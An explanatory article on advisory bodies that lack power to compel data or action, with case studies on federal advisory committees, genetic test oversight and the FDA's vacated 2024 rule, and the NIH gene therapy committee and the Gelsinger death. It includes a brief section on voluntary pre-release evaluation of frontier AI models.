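# Advisory bodies that cannot compel data or action from developers

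## What advisory bodies can ask for and what they cannot enforce

An advisory body issues findings or recommendations that the recipient is free to reject. The recipient may be a regulator, a minister or the company whose product the body has examined. Governments and companies have set up such bodies to review genetic tests, gene therapies, prescription drugs, driver-assistance systems, cloud computing and, more recently, frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models). The members are usually outside specialists, and they tend to recommend a test, a warning label, the disclosure of some data or a change in design.

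In most of these fields, the developer (the company or research team that makes the product) also holds most of the data on it. Advisers may therefore need the developer's cooperation both to give useful advice and to have it take effect. How much they achieve depends a good deal on what they can do when the developer doesn't cooperate.

### The two powers

Power to compel data is legal authority to demand documents, testimony or access, with a penalty for refusal. The most familiar form is a subpoena, a formal order to produce records or appear as a witness. Power to compel action is legal authority to block, recall, relabel or change a product. A body can have either power without the other, though critics who say a body "has no teeth" often confuse the two.

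| | Can compel action | Cannot compel action |
|---|---|---|
| **Can compel data** | US Food and Drug Administration (FDA): a drug maker must submit trial data and cannot sell a new drug without approval | US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB): it can subpoena accident records but cannot order a recall |
| **Cannot compel data** | Meta's Oversight Board, with reservations: its rulings on individual posts bind the company | UK AI Security Institute: it tests models that developers agree to share |

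The FDA is a regulator and is in the table only for comparison. The Oversight Board is harder to classify. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, created this panel of academics, journalists and civil society figures to hear appeals against its moderation decisions. Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work* explains that the Board issues binding rulings on whether Meta was right to remove a post or leave it up, and non-binding recommendations on the rules that apply to all users. The Board belongs in the bottom row because it is a private panel with no subpoena power. Its rulings bind Meta because Meta agreed to obey them, which is weaker than legal authority, and they cover individual posts, not the design of the product.

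Cleaner examples of bodies that can compel action but not data are hard to find, because a body that can withhold approval can usually get the data by refusing to approve anything until it arrives. Access to data does not bring the same power over action. The NTSB, for example, can obtain a carmaker's records but cannot require the carmaker to change the car.

### The Federal Advisory Committee Act

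The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA), which Congress passed in 1972, sets the line between advice and decision for committees that advise the United States government. Presidents, agencies and Congress create these committees to get expertise and policy advice from outside the federal government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* (2024). The Act, now a chapter of the US Code's *Government Organization and Employees* (2024), covers any committee, panel, task force or similar group that a statute, the President or an agency establishes or uses to obtain advice. It excludes committees that the National Academy of Sciences or the National Academy of Public Administration creates, and groups made up wholly of federal employees.

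In the findings that open the US Code chapter on these committees, Congress declares that their function "should be advisory only". Under a stricter operative clause, decisions on a matter before a committee "shall be made solely by the President or an officer of the Federal Government" unless a statute or presidential directive provides otherwise. Even a unanimous committee vote therefore has no legal force of its own.

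The Act does let the public see the advice. Meetings are open, and the eCFR's *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (2025), the current regulation on running these committees, normally requires agencies to announce them at least seven days ahead. Anyone may file a written statement. The committee keeps detailed minutes, and the public can inspect its working papers unless freedom-of-information law exempts them. An agency head may close a session but must give the reasons in writing, and the committee must then publish a summary of its activities at least once a year.

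The Act also requires a membership "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented", and safeguards to keep the appointing authority from improperly influencing the advice. These requirements are in tension with the rules on tenure. Unless a statute or directive provides otherwise, whoever appointed the members can remove them at any time, and the committee expires after two years unless renewed.

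A dispute over vaccine advice has tested the balance requirement in court. In 2025 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. removed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, which makes recommendations to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and chose replacements. Medical groups sued. The Cyprus Mail's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (2026) reports that a district judge ruled in March 2026 that Kennedy had not complied with the Act. The judge blocked 13 appointees and set aside votes the committee had taken under Kennedy, including one to downgrade the recommendation on hepatitis B vaccine for newborns. The government appealed against the block on the appointees but not against the loss of the votes. At the hearing on 6 October 2026, the chief judge of the appeals court said that the order did not explain why blocking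 them was lawful.

The committee has not met since the March ruling, has cancelled two meetings, and has given no new advice for more than six months. A court can enforce balance, at least at first instance, but it could not create a balanced committee.

### The path of a recommendation

A recommendation passes through six stages, and different people can stop it at each.

On a federal advisory committee, an official of the agency that will receive the advice has much of the control over which questions the committee considers. Under the US Code, the committee can meet only if a designated federal officer calls the meeting or approves it in advance. The officer must attend, may adjourn the meeting whenever he or she thinks the public interest requires it, and approves the agenda unless the committee advises the President. An agency can therefore avoid having to reject unwelcome advice by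 never putting the question to the committee. A company that appoints its own panel has at least as much control, since it writes the panel's terms of reference.

An advisory body can ask a developer for information, but the developer can stop the body's work by refusing or, perhaps more often, narrow it by supplying some records and withholding others. Only a body with the power to compel data can override a refusal.

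Some advisory bodies need the developer's approval to publish their findings. The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) gives federal committees something close to a right to publish without it, by opening their records to the public. An adviser working under contract has only the publication rights the contract grants. If the contract requires the developer's approval, the developer can delay a report until it is no longer useful or remove damaging passages.

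A recommendation can next fail at the addressee's reply, even if nobody explicitly rejects it. Some addressees must respond to recommendations but don't have to accept them. When the NTSB sends a safety recommendation to the Secretary of Transportation, the US Code requires a formal written response within 90 days. The section, *Secretary of Transportation’s responses to safety recommendations*, allows the Secretary to adopt all of the recommendation, adopt part of it or refuse, and requires a proposed timetable for whatever the Secretary agrees to adopt. The US Department of Transportation's *DOT Order 2000.2* (2026) shortens the deadline to 30 days for urgent recommendations and directs the department's agencies to send the NTSB regular written updates on every open recommendation.

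The duty in that section falls on the Secretary. A car manufacturer that receives a recommendation from the same investigators has no such deadline. Under FACA, the President or a delegate must send Congress either proposals for action or reasons for inaction within a year of a presidential committee's public report, but the Act sets no matching deadline for an agency head who receives advice from an ordinary agency committee.

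If an advisory body makes a recommendation to a developer, that company decides whether to act on it. If the recommendation goes to a regulator, the regulator may accept it but still need a new rule, a budget or a favourable court ruling before the developer has to change anything.

Finally, someone has to check that the action happened. This requires new information, so the developer can obstruct it just as it could the original inquiry. Often nobody is left to check, because the committee has expired or the contract has run out.

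### Getting information without a subpoena

An adviser who cannot compel data can still ask for it. Developers submit material voluntarily when they want a favourable opinion or fear being misrepresented in a badly informed report. They may share a lot, but they choose the material and may later limit or withdraw access to it. The adviser may have no way to tell what is missing.

Developers will usually show an advisory body more under a confidentiality agreement, because it keeps their trade secrets private. Federal committees can achieve a similar effect by closing a session to the public. But the agreement may restrict what the advisory body can publish, and outsiders have little reason to trust a finding whose evidence they cannot see.

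Public hearings bring in people whom the developer does not control. FACA lets interested persons attend, appear or file statements, within reasonable rules, so patients, competitors and critics can all put evidence on the record. The developer does not have to attend. Advisory bodies can use published literature without anyone's permission, but it lags behind the product, and companies may never publish the studies that went badly. Interviews with employees, former employees and customers can fill some of the gaps, particularly about how decisions were made. However, the people who know most may have signed non-disclosure agreements, and an adviser without legal powers can do little to protect them.

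When a developer refuses outright, an adviser has two options left. The first is to refer the matter to a body with legal powers, for example by asking a regulator to demand the missing records. Referral works only if some authority has jurisdiction over the product and is willing to pursue the matter. The second is to name the companies that refused. This is easy for an adviser with the right to publish, and it puts pressure on a developer whose customers, investors or legislators are paying attention, but it may also end the cooperation. An adviser who hopes to return to the same company next year therefore has a reason to describe a refusal gently or leave it out, so a report that mentions no refusals is weak evidence that there were none.

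### Reply, acceptance and adoption

Claims about an advisory body's influence usually rest on a percentage, which depends on what one counts. Suppose a body sends a developer ten recommendations, and the developer answers nine, accepts six and carries out three within a year. A press office could truthfully quote a 90% reply rate, a 60% acceptance rate or a 30% adoption rate.

A refusal counts as a reply, and three of the nine replies in this example were refusals. A refusal is still more useful than silence, because critics can examine the reasons given for it. Accepting a recommendation only states an intention. The product or the way the developer works changes only when the developer adopts the recommendation, which means carrying it out. After a year, the developer had adopted only half of the recommendations it had accepted.

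The NTSB records these events separately. *Aviation Recommendations*, a page from PHMSA, the US agency that regulates the transport of hazardous materials, lists five of the NTSB's labels for recommendations that are still open. One label is for recommendations that await a response, and another is for those whose response has arrived but has not been graded. The other three mark a response as acceptable, as an acceptable alternative or as unacceptable. An "Open Acceptable Response" means that the addressee has given a satisfactory answer but has not finished carrying out the recommendation. The NTSB awards the grade itself rather than leaving it to the addressee.

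Figures on Meta's Oversight Board are harder to interpret because they count promises and existing practice together with completed changes. In its annual report for 2024, the Oversight Board (2026) counted 317 recommendations to Meta since 2021. It put 74% of them in a single group that combines those Meta had implemented, those in progress, and those Meta described as work it already does. Recommendations in the last category may have been sensible, but they are not evidence that the Board changed anything.

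Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) counts 326 recommendations to which the company had responded by December 2025, but this is a count of replies rather than completed work. In the appendix, Meta sorts the recommendations it tracked in the second half of 2025 by status, and the entries add up to 21 complete, 49 in progress, 17 long term and 2 with no further updates. Complete items make up 24% of those 89. This share can't be compared directly with the Board's 74%, because a half-yearly list may well omit work that Meta finished earlier. It does show how much of a respectable total can be unfinished work, and Meta, whose conduct is in question, assigns the status labels itself.

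### Why "regulated" only partly describes AI developers

A drug company may not sell a new drug until a public authority has reviewed the evidence and approved it. Frontier AI developers are regulated less strictly. European and American statutes impose some duties on them, such as reporting serious incidents, and laws on fraud, contracts and consumer protection apply to them as to any business. But most outside review of a model before its release depends on the developer's consent. The developer decides which evaluators to admit, which version of the model they test, how long they have, what they may publish and, afterward, whether to release the model. Evaluators who think the release unwise can usually do no more than say so, and only if their agreement with the developer permits it.

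FACA does not cover these arrangements either. According to the eCFR, the Act does not apply to a committee that a non-federal body creates and the executive branch does not actually manage or control. That includes a safety panel appointed by an AI company. The Act does not require the panel to meet in public, balance its membership, keep minutes or make its papers available to the public, even when it is considering a public danger that a federal committee would ordinarily have to discuss in the open. A company can write such rules into the panel's charter, but it can also remove them unless it has bound itself in some other way.

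## Genetic tests: advice on testing, labelling and disclosure

Many genetic tests in the United States have reached patients without any federal check on whether they predict disease. Federal review has depended on how the developer supplies the test. A company that sells a test as a kit to laboratories needs FDA clearance or approval. A laboratory that designs a test and runs it only on its own premises has, in practice, needed neither. These in-house tests, once called "home brews" and now called laboratory-developed tests, made up most new genetic tests by 2000. That year, a federal advisory committee recommended that the FDA review all new genetic tests, including in-house ones. In 2024 the FDA issued a rule extending its oversight to in-house tests, but a federal court struck it down in 2025.

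### How the committee gathered evidence

The committee was created on the advice of an earlier panel, a task force of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Department of Energy that finished a review of genetic testing in 1997. In the review's concluding chapter, which appears in the National Human Genome Research Institute's *Promoting Safe and Effective Genetic Testing in the United States*, the task force recommended that developers submit their validation data to outside reviewers before a test entered routine use. It suggested professional societies, consensus panels and federal agencies as possible reviewers but did not choose among them. It also asked the Secretary of Health and Human Services to appoint an advisory committee to carry its proposals forward. This was probably the easiest of its requests to grant, and the department chartered the committee in June 1998.

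The new committee's 13 members included geneticists, physicians, lawyers, a nurse and a senior executive of the biotechnology company Genzyme. Officials from six health agencies, including the FDA, sat with the members but did not vote. In June 1999 David Satcher, the Surgeon General, asked the committee whether the oversight of genetic tests was adequate, and gave it nine months to answer.

The Secretary's Advisory Committee on Genetic Testing's *Enhancing the Oversight of Genetic Tests* (2000) describes an unusually wide consultation. The committee mailed a discussion paper to 2,500 people and organisations, published it in the government's official gazette and invited comments online. More than 250 people attended a public meeting in Baltimore in January 2000. The committee received nearly 400 comments from patients, doctors, companies, churches and state health departments. It considered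 their arguments but did not analyse them statistically, because the respondents were not a representative sample. It also reviewed more than 70 scholarly articles. It then published draft recommendations and received nearly 60 more sets of comments before finalising the text in June.

From all this the committee learned a lot about what patients and laboratories wanted and feared, but much less about how well particular tests worked. The FDA's drug committees work from data that a manufacturer must submit on a single product. This committee did not review individual tests and could not make laboratories hand over unpublished results. It knew such results existed, since it noted that only some data on genetic tests were public.

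### Accurate measurement and poor prediction

The committee proposed judging a test by three technical measures and by its social consequences, such as stigma. Analytical validity is how reliably a laboratory detects what it is looking for, such as a particular gene variant. Clinical validity is how accurately the result identifies people who have the disease or will develop it. Clinical utility is the value of the result to the person who receives it, which depends largely on whether they can act on it.

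A test can do very well on the first measure and badly on the second. Suppose a laboratory tests 10,000 healthy adults for a variant that raises the risk of a bowel disease. One in a hundred carries the variant, and the laboratory finds all 100 carriers with no false positives. Over their lifetimes, 10% of carriers develop the disease, compared with 2% of everyone else.

| | Develop the disease | Stay well | Total |
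|---|---|---|---|
| **Positive result** | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| **Negative result** | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| **Total** | 208 | 9,792 | 10,000 |

The laboratory test detects all carriers (100% analytical sensitivity) and correctly identifies all non-carriers (100% analytical specificity), but it predicts disease poorly. Only 10 of the 100 people with a positive result fall ill, a positive predictive value of 10%. The test also misses 198 of the 208 people who fall ill, so its clinical sensitivity is just under 5%. A negative result is right 98% of the time, but it adds little information because 97.9% of the whole group stay well anyway.

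Clinical utility depends on what doctors can offer. If regular colonoscopies prevent the disease, 10 carriers may benefit and 90 will have the procedure without benefit. If doctors can do nothing, a positive result mostly brings worry, although the committee pointed out that some people value knowing and others would rather not know. A new treatment could make the same test far more useful.

This laboratory would pass a federal inspection. Under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA), laboratories that test patients must hold a certificate, employ qualified staff and be inspected every two years. They must also establish a test's analytical validity before offering it. But the agency that ran the programme considered clinical validity and clinical utility to be outside CLIA.

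Clinical validity also varies with the people who take the test. The committee's example was BRCA1, a gene in which some mutations raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. The early data came from a small, highly selected group of families with several cases of cancer each. A woman without that family history could not assume that the same risk applied to her. The committee thought laboratories should have released the test with a disclaimer saying so.

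### What the committee asked for

The committee wanted the FDA to be responsible for the review, approval and labelling of every new genetic test that had moved beyond basic research. The developer would supply data on analytical and clinical validity, and the FDA would also examine any claims about clinical utility. A test would get the closest scrutiny if it predicted a future disease, few carriers of the variant fell ill and no proven treatment existed. Tests used only to manage patients who already had symptoms would get much less.

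The committee had not yet worked out how to sort tests into these classes. It promised a method by the autumn of 2000 and asked for detailed modelling, before FDA review began, of how review would affect the cost and availability of tests. These precautions were sensible, but they also gave the FDA defensible reasons to wait.

The FDA already had some labelling rules for the active ingredients that laboratories buy to build their own tests. The label had to state that the ingredient's "analytical and performance characteristics are not established", and the laboratory's report of a result had to say that the FDA had not cleared or approved the test. A doctor could learn from this that the FDA had not checked the test, but not how often a positive result would be wrong. The committee's proposal would have put the FDA in charge of the labelling of the whole test. The committee also called on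 the FDA and the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive advertising, to enforce their existing rules on how companies promoted genetic tests.

The recommendations on disclosure were less definite. No rule then required laboratories to tell doctors or patients what data they had on a test's validity, or that they had none. The committee said that developers should gather and share data on clinical validity and utility, and that laboratories should be "encouraged or required" to make their data available in an understandable form. This wording left the department to decide whether disclosure would be voluntary or mandatory, which would have mattered a great deal to a laboratory with valuable proprietary data. Elsewhere the committee said more firmly that proprietary considerations should not inhibit the creation of complete data sets.

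Data collection after sale mattered because it takes years to see which of the healthy people who take a predictive test fall ill. The committee was willing to let tests reach patients before the evidence was complete if developers kept collecting it. The FDA could make this a condition of approval. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) would design the data formats and oversee the pooling of results, without information that identified patients. This arrangement relied on FDA review, because the FDA cannot impose conditions of approval on a laboratory that does not need its approval.

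### The laboratories' case against FDA review

Industry and professional groups strongly opposed a larger role for the FDA when the Secretary's Advisory Committee on Genetic Testing published its draft. Their concern about cost was reasonable, particularly for rare diseases. A laboratory that runs a test for a few dozen families a year cannot spread the expense of an FDA application over many sales, and may stop offering the test. One member of the public wanted access to such tests "even before validity is confirmed". The committee accepted much of this and warned that if the FDA applied its existing methods unchanged, small laboratories could face costs they could not afford and developers might never create some tests.

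A related worry was that laboratories might run outdated tests while waiting for approval of each revision, since researchers keep finding new variants. The committee proposed lighter review for tests of lower concern and a process flexible enough to take account of new knowledge.

Laboratories could also argue that CLIA, some states and professional accreditors already regulated them. This is a good argument against duplicate inspections, but it doesn't address the committee's main concern. CLIA inspectors check whether a laboratory measures a variant correctly, and the bowel-disease test above would satisfy them.

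The last objection was legal. The FDA regulates medical devices, and laboratories argued that a test their own staff design and perform is a professional service, outside the FDA's authority. In 2000 the FDA maintained that it had the authority but had chosen not to use it, partly because it estimated that there were more in-house tests than it could review. The objection had little practical effect for the next two decades, since the FDA mostly did not try to regulate these tests.

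### A second committee repeats the advice

The recommendations went to the Secretary, who had no statutory deadline for answering them. One part of the plan was already under way. In May 2000 the department had announced that it intended to strengthen the CLIA rules for genetic testing, which it planned to do by creating a genetics specialty. Specialties are the categories the government has traditionally used to impose proficiency testing, which requires a laboratory to correctly analyse specimens whose properties the examiners already know.

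The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs CLIA, never created the specialty. *Comments on Draft Report on the U.S. System of Oversight*, by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, reports that CMS repeatedly assured its own advisers that it would propose the specialty, and in April 2006 gave November of that year as the target date. CMS changed course that summer, and in August 2007 it rejected a petition for the specialty from Public Citizen and two genetics organisations.

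By then a successor, the Secretary's Advisory Committee on Genetics, Health, and Society, was at work. The department had chartered it in 2002, and it named the oversight of genetic testing as a priority in 2004. Its *U.S. System of Oversight of Genetic Testing* (2008) repeats much of the earlier diagnosis. CLIA required proficiency testing for only 83 substances, none of them a genetic test as such. CLIA still did not require laboratories to show clinical validity, and the committee found only a few studies of the clinical utility of specific tests. The committee recommended that the FDA address all laboratory tests, whether sold as kits or made in-house. It had concluded that the concerns about genetic tests were generally the same as those about other complex tests, so a special regime for genetics made little sense.

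The successor committee also asked for a mandatory public registry of laboratory tests, with information on their validity, because nobody knew how many genetic tests were on offer or who was performing them. It endorsed voluntary listing only as a stopgap.

The draft had been much weaker, proposing a five-year trial of voluntary registration. Public Citizen criticised it for leaving out mandatory proficiency testing and vigorous FDA review. The group pointed out that a voluntary directory had existed for 14 years and had produced the gap described in the draft. It also objected that the 33-member task force behind the draft included no consumer or patient group. One of the signatories, Neil Holtzman, had edited the 1997 task force's report. The final version moved towards the critics by proposing a mandatory registry, a role for the FDA in all laboratory tests, and proficiency testing wherever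 suitable materials existed, but it did not revive the specialty. The advisers seem to have had less influence on the department than public comment had on them.

Public Citizen wrote that the department had "almost entirely ignored" the earlier recommendations. The evidence supports this charge for the central recommendation. Public Citizen counted more than 1,200 laboratory-developed genetic tests at the end of 2007, while the FDA had approved only about a dozen genetic tests of any kind. But the charge is slightly overstated, because the 2000 committee had also asked for a multidisciplinary group to evaluate tests already on the market, and by 2008 the CDC had a programme that assessed the evidence for genetic tests. The successor committee wanted to build on that programme.

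The department did not create the mandatory registry. Instead, the NIH opened the Genetic Testing Registry in 2012. Laboratories submit information voluntarily, and the NIH does not independently verify it. A doctor can use the registry to find a test and read the laboratory's claims about it, but a laboratory with poor validation data can leave out the data or not take part at all.

New York did more than the federal government. It requires any laboratory that solicits and receives specimens from the state, wherever the laboratory is, to get state approval before offering a genetic test to patients. The Secretary's Advisory Committee on Genetics, Health, and Society cited an estimate that 75% of the genetic specimens tested in the country came under this system. The figure comes from a presentation by a New York health official, so it may be too high. Even so, the size of the system is strong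 evidence that a government can review in-house tests before use.

### The 2024 rule and the court

On 6 May 2024 the FDA published a rule covering all laboratory-developed tests, nearly 24 years after the first committee had asked it to review the genetic ones. The rule changed the regulation itself only by adding ten words to the definition of diagnostic products, "including when the manufacturer of these products is a laboratory" (FDA, 2025). The rest of the 160-page document answered public comments and explained how the agency would end its policy of non-enforcement in five stages, according to Goodwin's *FDA Finalizes Rule and Sets Course to Phase In Oversight* (2024). The rule took effect on 5 July 2024.

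Laboratories sued, and on 31 March 2025 Judge Sean Jordan, of the federal district court for the Eastern District of Texas, ruled for them in *American Clinical Laboratory Association v. FDA*. According to Ropes & Gray's *District Court Embraces Loper Bright and Overturns FDA Laboratory Developed Test Rule* (2025), the judge found no statutory authority for the FDA to regulate these tests as devices and vacated the whole rule. He cited *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, in which the Supreme Court told judges in 2024 to stop deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law.

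In *Federal Court Vacates FDA Rule on Laboratory Developed Testing Services*, ACLA, the trade association that brought the case, welcomed the result and said that the court had accepted many of its main arguments. AABB's *FDA Formally Vacates LDT Final Rule* (2025) reports the practical objections of a coalition of health care organisations, which said that the rule could have burdened laboratories financially, discouraged innovation and harmed patient care. These objections were much the same as those of 2000. The judgment does not settle whether the predictions were right, because a court can find that an agency lacks a power without deciding whether that power would be useful.

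The government chose not to appeal, according to Levenson (2025). FDA's *Medical Devices; Laboratory Developed Tests; Implementation of Vacatur* (2025) restored the regulation's earlier wording, effective 19 September 2025. FDA's web page *Laboratory Developed Tests* (2026) lists the 2024 rule among its historical links and marks it as vacated.

Laboratories can therefore still offer in-house tests without FDA clearance or approval. Haynes Boone warns in *FDA Reverses Final Rule Regulating Laboratory Developed Tests* that this freedom covers only tests that a single laboratory designs, makes and uses, and that the FDA still regulates the rest. The law firm describes the position as a return to "enforcement discretion", but that term implies that the FDA has authority over these tests and chooses not to use it, and a court has held that it has no such authority.

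### Unwilling or unable

Proficiency testing is the clearest example of advice that failed because officials chose not to follow it. CLIA already gave the department the necessary power. According to a passage from the 2008 draft that Public Citizen quotes, Congress had intended the department to require proficiency testing for each type of clinical test unless the Secretary found this infeasible. CMS announced a specialty and set a date for it, then abandoned it without a court order to do so.

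Officials also had authority over misleading advertisements. In 2000 the first committee found that federal agencies had taken little action against false claims about genetic tests. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission, with the FDA and the CDC, warned consumers to be sceptical of home tests. In 2008 the successor committee was still asking agencies to strengthen enforcement against companies that made false claims.

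Some of the recommendations needed powers that the department did not have. CMS could not directly penalise a laboratory that operated without a CLIA certificate and instead had to report it to the department's inspector general. The first committee had also asked for a ban on genetic discrimination in employment and health insurance, which only Congress could enact. It did so in 2008 with the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act.

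The successor committee could not decide whether the CDC, CMS or the FDA should run a mandatory registry, because of practical and legal questions that it left for further analysis. Public Citizen thought the legal difficulty was small, since the FDA already ran a mandatory register of facilities that handle human tissue. Either way, the NIH could open a voluntary registry without settling these questions.

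FDA review failed for both reasons, at different times. Until 2024 the agency believed it had the authority but left most in-house tests alone. Lack of money explains part of this, and the first committee had said the work would need more resources. But the FDA could have started with the riskiest tests, as Public Citizen urged and the committee's graded scrutiny would have allowed. If the Texas court read the statute correctly, a rule in 2001 would have been just as unlawful as the one in 2024. But it might have survived, because courts deferred to agencies on ambiguous statutes until the Supreme Court ended that practice, less than two months after the FDA published its 2024 rule. If the earlier rule had been struck down, Congress would have known two decades sooner that only a new law could close the gap.

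CMS could still extend proficiency testing to more genetic tests, but this would improve only analytical validity. For clinical validity, the strongest pressure on a laboratory outside New York may come from insurers. The Secretary's Advisory Committee on Genetics, Health, and Society observed in 2008 that insurers were increasingly demanding evidence of clinical utility before they would pay for a test. An insurer can refuse to pay until the laboratory provides this evidence, though it can't order the laboratory to disclose anything. Insurers can't put this pressure on companies that sell tests directly to consumers, because the consumers pay for the tests themselves.

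## Gene therapy: the NIH committee that lost its approval power

The committees on genetic testing never had any power over a laboratory, but the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, which advised NIH on gene therapy, once did. Until October 1997, most American researchers needed its approval to start a new kind of gene therapy trial. After that, it could only comment. Less than two years later, a trial participant died, and NIH soon discovered that researchers had never told it about hundreds of deaths and illnesses in similar trials.

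### From approval to advice

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, and called the result recombinant DNA. They worried about the hazards and asked for a moratorium on such experiments. NIH set up the committee in the mid-1970s to write safety rules, and its first guidelines, in 1976, covered how to keep modified organisms inside the laboratory.

Gene therapy trials in patients came later. The therapy, which officials usually call gene transfer, treats a disease by putting genetic material into the patient's cells, most often inside a disabled virus called a vector. NIH's *Enhancing the Protection of Human Subjects in Gene Transfer Research* (2000), the report of a working group that reviewed the committee's role, dates the first guidance on these trials to 1990. Every early trial set a precedent, so the committee reviewed them individually. By 1995 it had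 recommended 113 trials for approval.

The committee could block a trial only because NIH required its approval. No statute gave it that power, so NIH could remove it without asking Congress, and did so in stages. In April 1995 NIH limited the approval requirement to novel trials, a change the committee itself had voted for the month before. A review panel that NIH appointed the same year concluded that the trials had been reasonably safe and that the committee was duplicating the FDA's work by examining every one. The following year NIH proposed to end the committee's review of trials altogether, according to *Recombinant DNA Research*, comments that the Biotechnology Industry Organization, a trade association, sent to NIH in 2001. The proposal was controversial, and under a compromise in October 1997 the committee kept its public review of novel trials but researchers no longer needed its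 approval.

A researcher now needed three permissions to enrol patients. The FDA had to authorise human testing, and had 30 days to decide. An institutional review board, the ethics committee at the researcher's own hospital or university, had to approve the trial, and so did an institutional biosafety committee, which assessed biological hazards. Under the guidelines, researchers were to get both local approvals before sending the plan to the NIH committee. The FDA worked independently and could authorise a trial before the NIH committee had seen it.

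The committee selected about one trial in ten for public discussion. By the time it discussed a trial, the researcher might already be treating patients. If members thought the dose was too high or the design unsafe, no procedure ensured that the researcher heard their concerns before the first patient enrolled.

### The death of Jesse Gelsinger

Jesse Gelsinger was 18 and had a partial deficiency of ornithine transcarbamylase, a liver enzyme the body needs to dispose of ammonia. Boys with none of the enzyme usually die within two weeks of birth, but Gelsinger was not gravely ill when he joined a trial at the University of Pennsylvania. The trial tested safety, and his father later told the NIH committee that Jesse had taken part to help others.

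The researchers planned to treat 18 people in six groups of three. They infused a modified adenovirus, a type of virus that often causes respiratory infections, into the artery that supplies the liver. They gave each group a higher dose than the last, from 140 billion virus particles to 38 trillion. Gelsinger received the highest dose in September 1999 and died.

The committee's report, *Assessment of Adenoviral Vector Safety and Toxicity* (2002), concludes that the virus most likely killed him. The dose seems to have quickly saturated the receptors in his liver and spread to the rest of his body. It set off an immune reaction that led to abnormal clotting, respiratory distress and the failure of several organs. The participant before him had received almost as much, 36 trillion particles. About 80 trials had used adenovirus since 1993. Toxicity apparently rose very steeply over a narrow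 range of doses, so results from the other trials might have helped researchers find the dose at which it became dangerous.

After the death, the FDA immediately halted the trial, and in October it halted two others that delivered high doses to the liver. NIH sent letters, first to alert the committee and the local biosafety committees, and then to request safety data from about 70 researchers. Most replied, but their data generally showed little or nothing about where the virus went in the body, perhaps because few had measured it.

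NIH registered the Pennsylvania trial in 1995, and the committee reviewed it before losing its approval power in 1997, so the dates don't support blaming the death on that loss. NIH's *Minutes of Symposium and Meeting* (1999) record that 15 of the 22 members who had reviewed the original plan wrote to the Secretary of Health and Human Services after the death. They complained that researchers were not reporting later changes in their trials to the committee, which therefore could not reliably follow a trial after approving it.

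The FDA, which did have legal powers, had also missed important information. California Healthline's *GENE THERAPY*, a digest of newspaper reports, describes earlier liver damage that should have stopped the Pennsylvania trial but that the researchers never reported to the FDA. California Healthline also reports that FDA officials told senators in February 2000 that they had not found violations at Pennsylvania sooner because staff shortages had forced them to rely on written reports from the scientists instead of inspections.

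### The reports that NIH never received

Researchers had begun withholding safety information from public discussion before Gelsinger died. In July and August 1999, NIH received several reports marked "confidential" that described adverse events, meaning any harm to a participant during a trial, whatever its cause. The committee met in public, so it could not properly discuss these reports. At its meeting on 2 and 3 September, it declared that researchers must not mark any part of an adverse event report confidential. NIH learned of Gelsinger's death on 20 September.

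In November newspapers disclosed that researchers had failed to report at least six deaths to NIH, according to BioCentury's *Adverse publicity rattles gene therapy* (1999). Replies to NIH's letters then described 691 serious adverse events in adenovirus trials, 652 of which NIH had never seen, according to a California Healthline digest of 1 February 2000. Researchers had therefore reported only 39 on time, or 5.6%. *Gene Therapy*, a page from the Office of Representative Henry Waxman, confirms the figure of 652 by listing his request to NIH for copies of those reports. NIH later raised the total to 970, according to California Healthline's *HUMAN TRIALS*. If none of the additional events had reached NIH on time, the share reported on time falls to 4%.

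These numbers measure a failure to report and are weak evidence of how dangerous gene therapy was, because many participants had advanced cancer and would have died anyway. Waxman suggested that gene therapy was responsible for 38 deaths among 48 patients in a lung cancer trial. The Biotechnology Industry Organization replied that a later review had linked none of the 38 to the treatment. The association had an interest in saying so, but California Healthline reported that NIH had also found no sign that the therapy caused the deaths. Still, outsiders could not begin to check such explanations until they had the reports.

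Some researchers said they thought their duty to report to NIH had ended when the committee lost its approval power. This is a poor excuse, since every approval letter stated the duty plainly. Others admitted that disclosing deaths and illnesses could "shake investor confidence" in a gene therapy company.

The duty to report to NIH came from guidelines that researchers had to follow if NIH funded their trial, or if their institution received NIH money for any recombinant DNA research. Other trials were not covered. Press accounts imprecisely described this duty as federal law; FDA regulations imposed a separate reporting duty. Because the guidelines were a condition of funding, NIH could threaten to withdraw the money, but the committee itself had no power to penalize anyone.

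| | FDA | NIH and its committee |
|---|---|---|
| **Trials covered** | All gene therapy trials | Trials with a link to NIH funding |
| **Who had to report** | The sponsor, which held the FDA application | The investigator who ran the trial |
| **What they had to report quickly** | Events that were serious, unexpected and associated with the product | All serious events |
| **Who could see the reports** | FDA staff, with narrow exceptions | The public |
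| **Power to halt a trial** | Yes | No |

Jay Siegel, a senior FDA official, said in 2000 that his agency had received all the necessary reports in time, according to Seachrist's coverage of the committee's meeting in the trade publication BioWorld. The Pennsylvania liver cases suggest that he overstated compliance. Even if compliance with the FDA's rules was much better than with the NIH's, the threat of punishment may not be the only reason. The FDA also asked for reports of fewer events and kept them confidential. Confidentiality alone gave a company worried about its share price good reason to prefer reporting to the FDA.

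### Review before enrolment

The NIH director, Harold Varmus, asked a working group of scientists, doctors, ethicists and members of the public whether the committee should get its approval power back. The group reported in July 2000 that the loss had probably done harm. The committee had been able to set policy on what was scientifically and ethically acceptable by approving some trials and refusing others. Many people also felt that the change had made membership less attractive and had given researchers the impression that the committee's recommendations were unimportant.

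The NIH working group nevertheless did not propose restoring the power. Novel trials already faced review by the FDA and the two local boards, plus scientific peer review if they sought NIH money, and many people believed that this was enough. A further veto could also be confused with NIH's decisions on funding. When the working group pressed the committee's members on whether they wanted the power back, it found that they mainly wanted an assurance that nobody would enrol in a novel trial before the committee had reviewed it.

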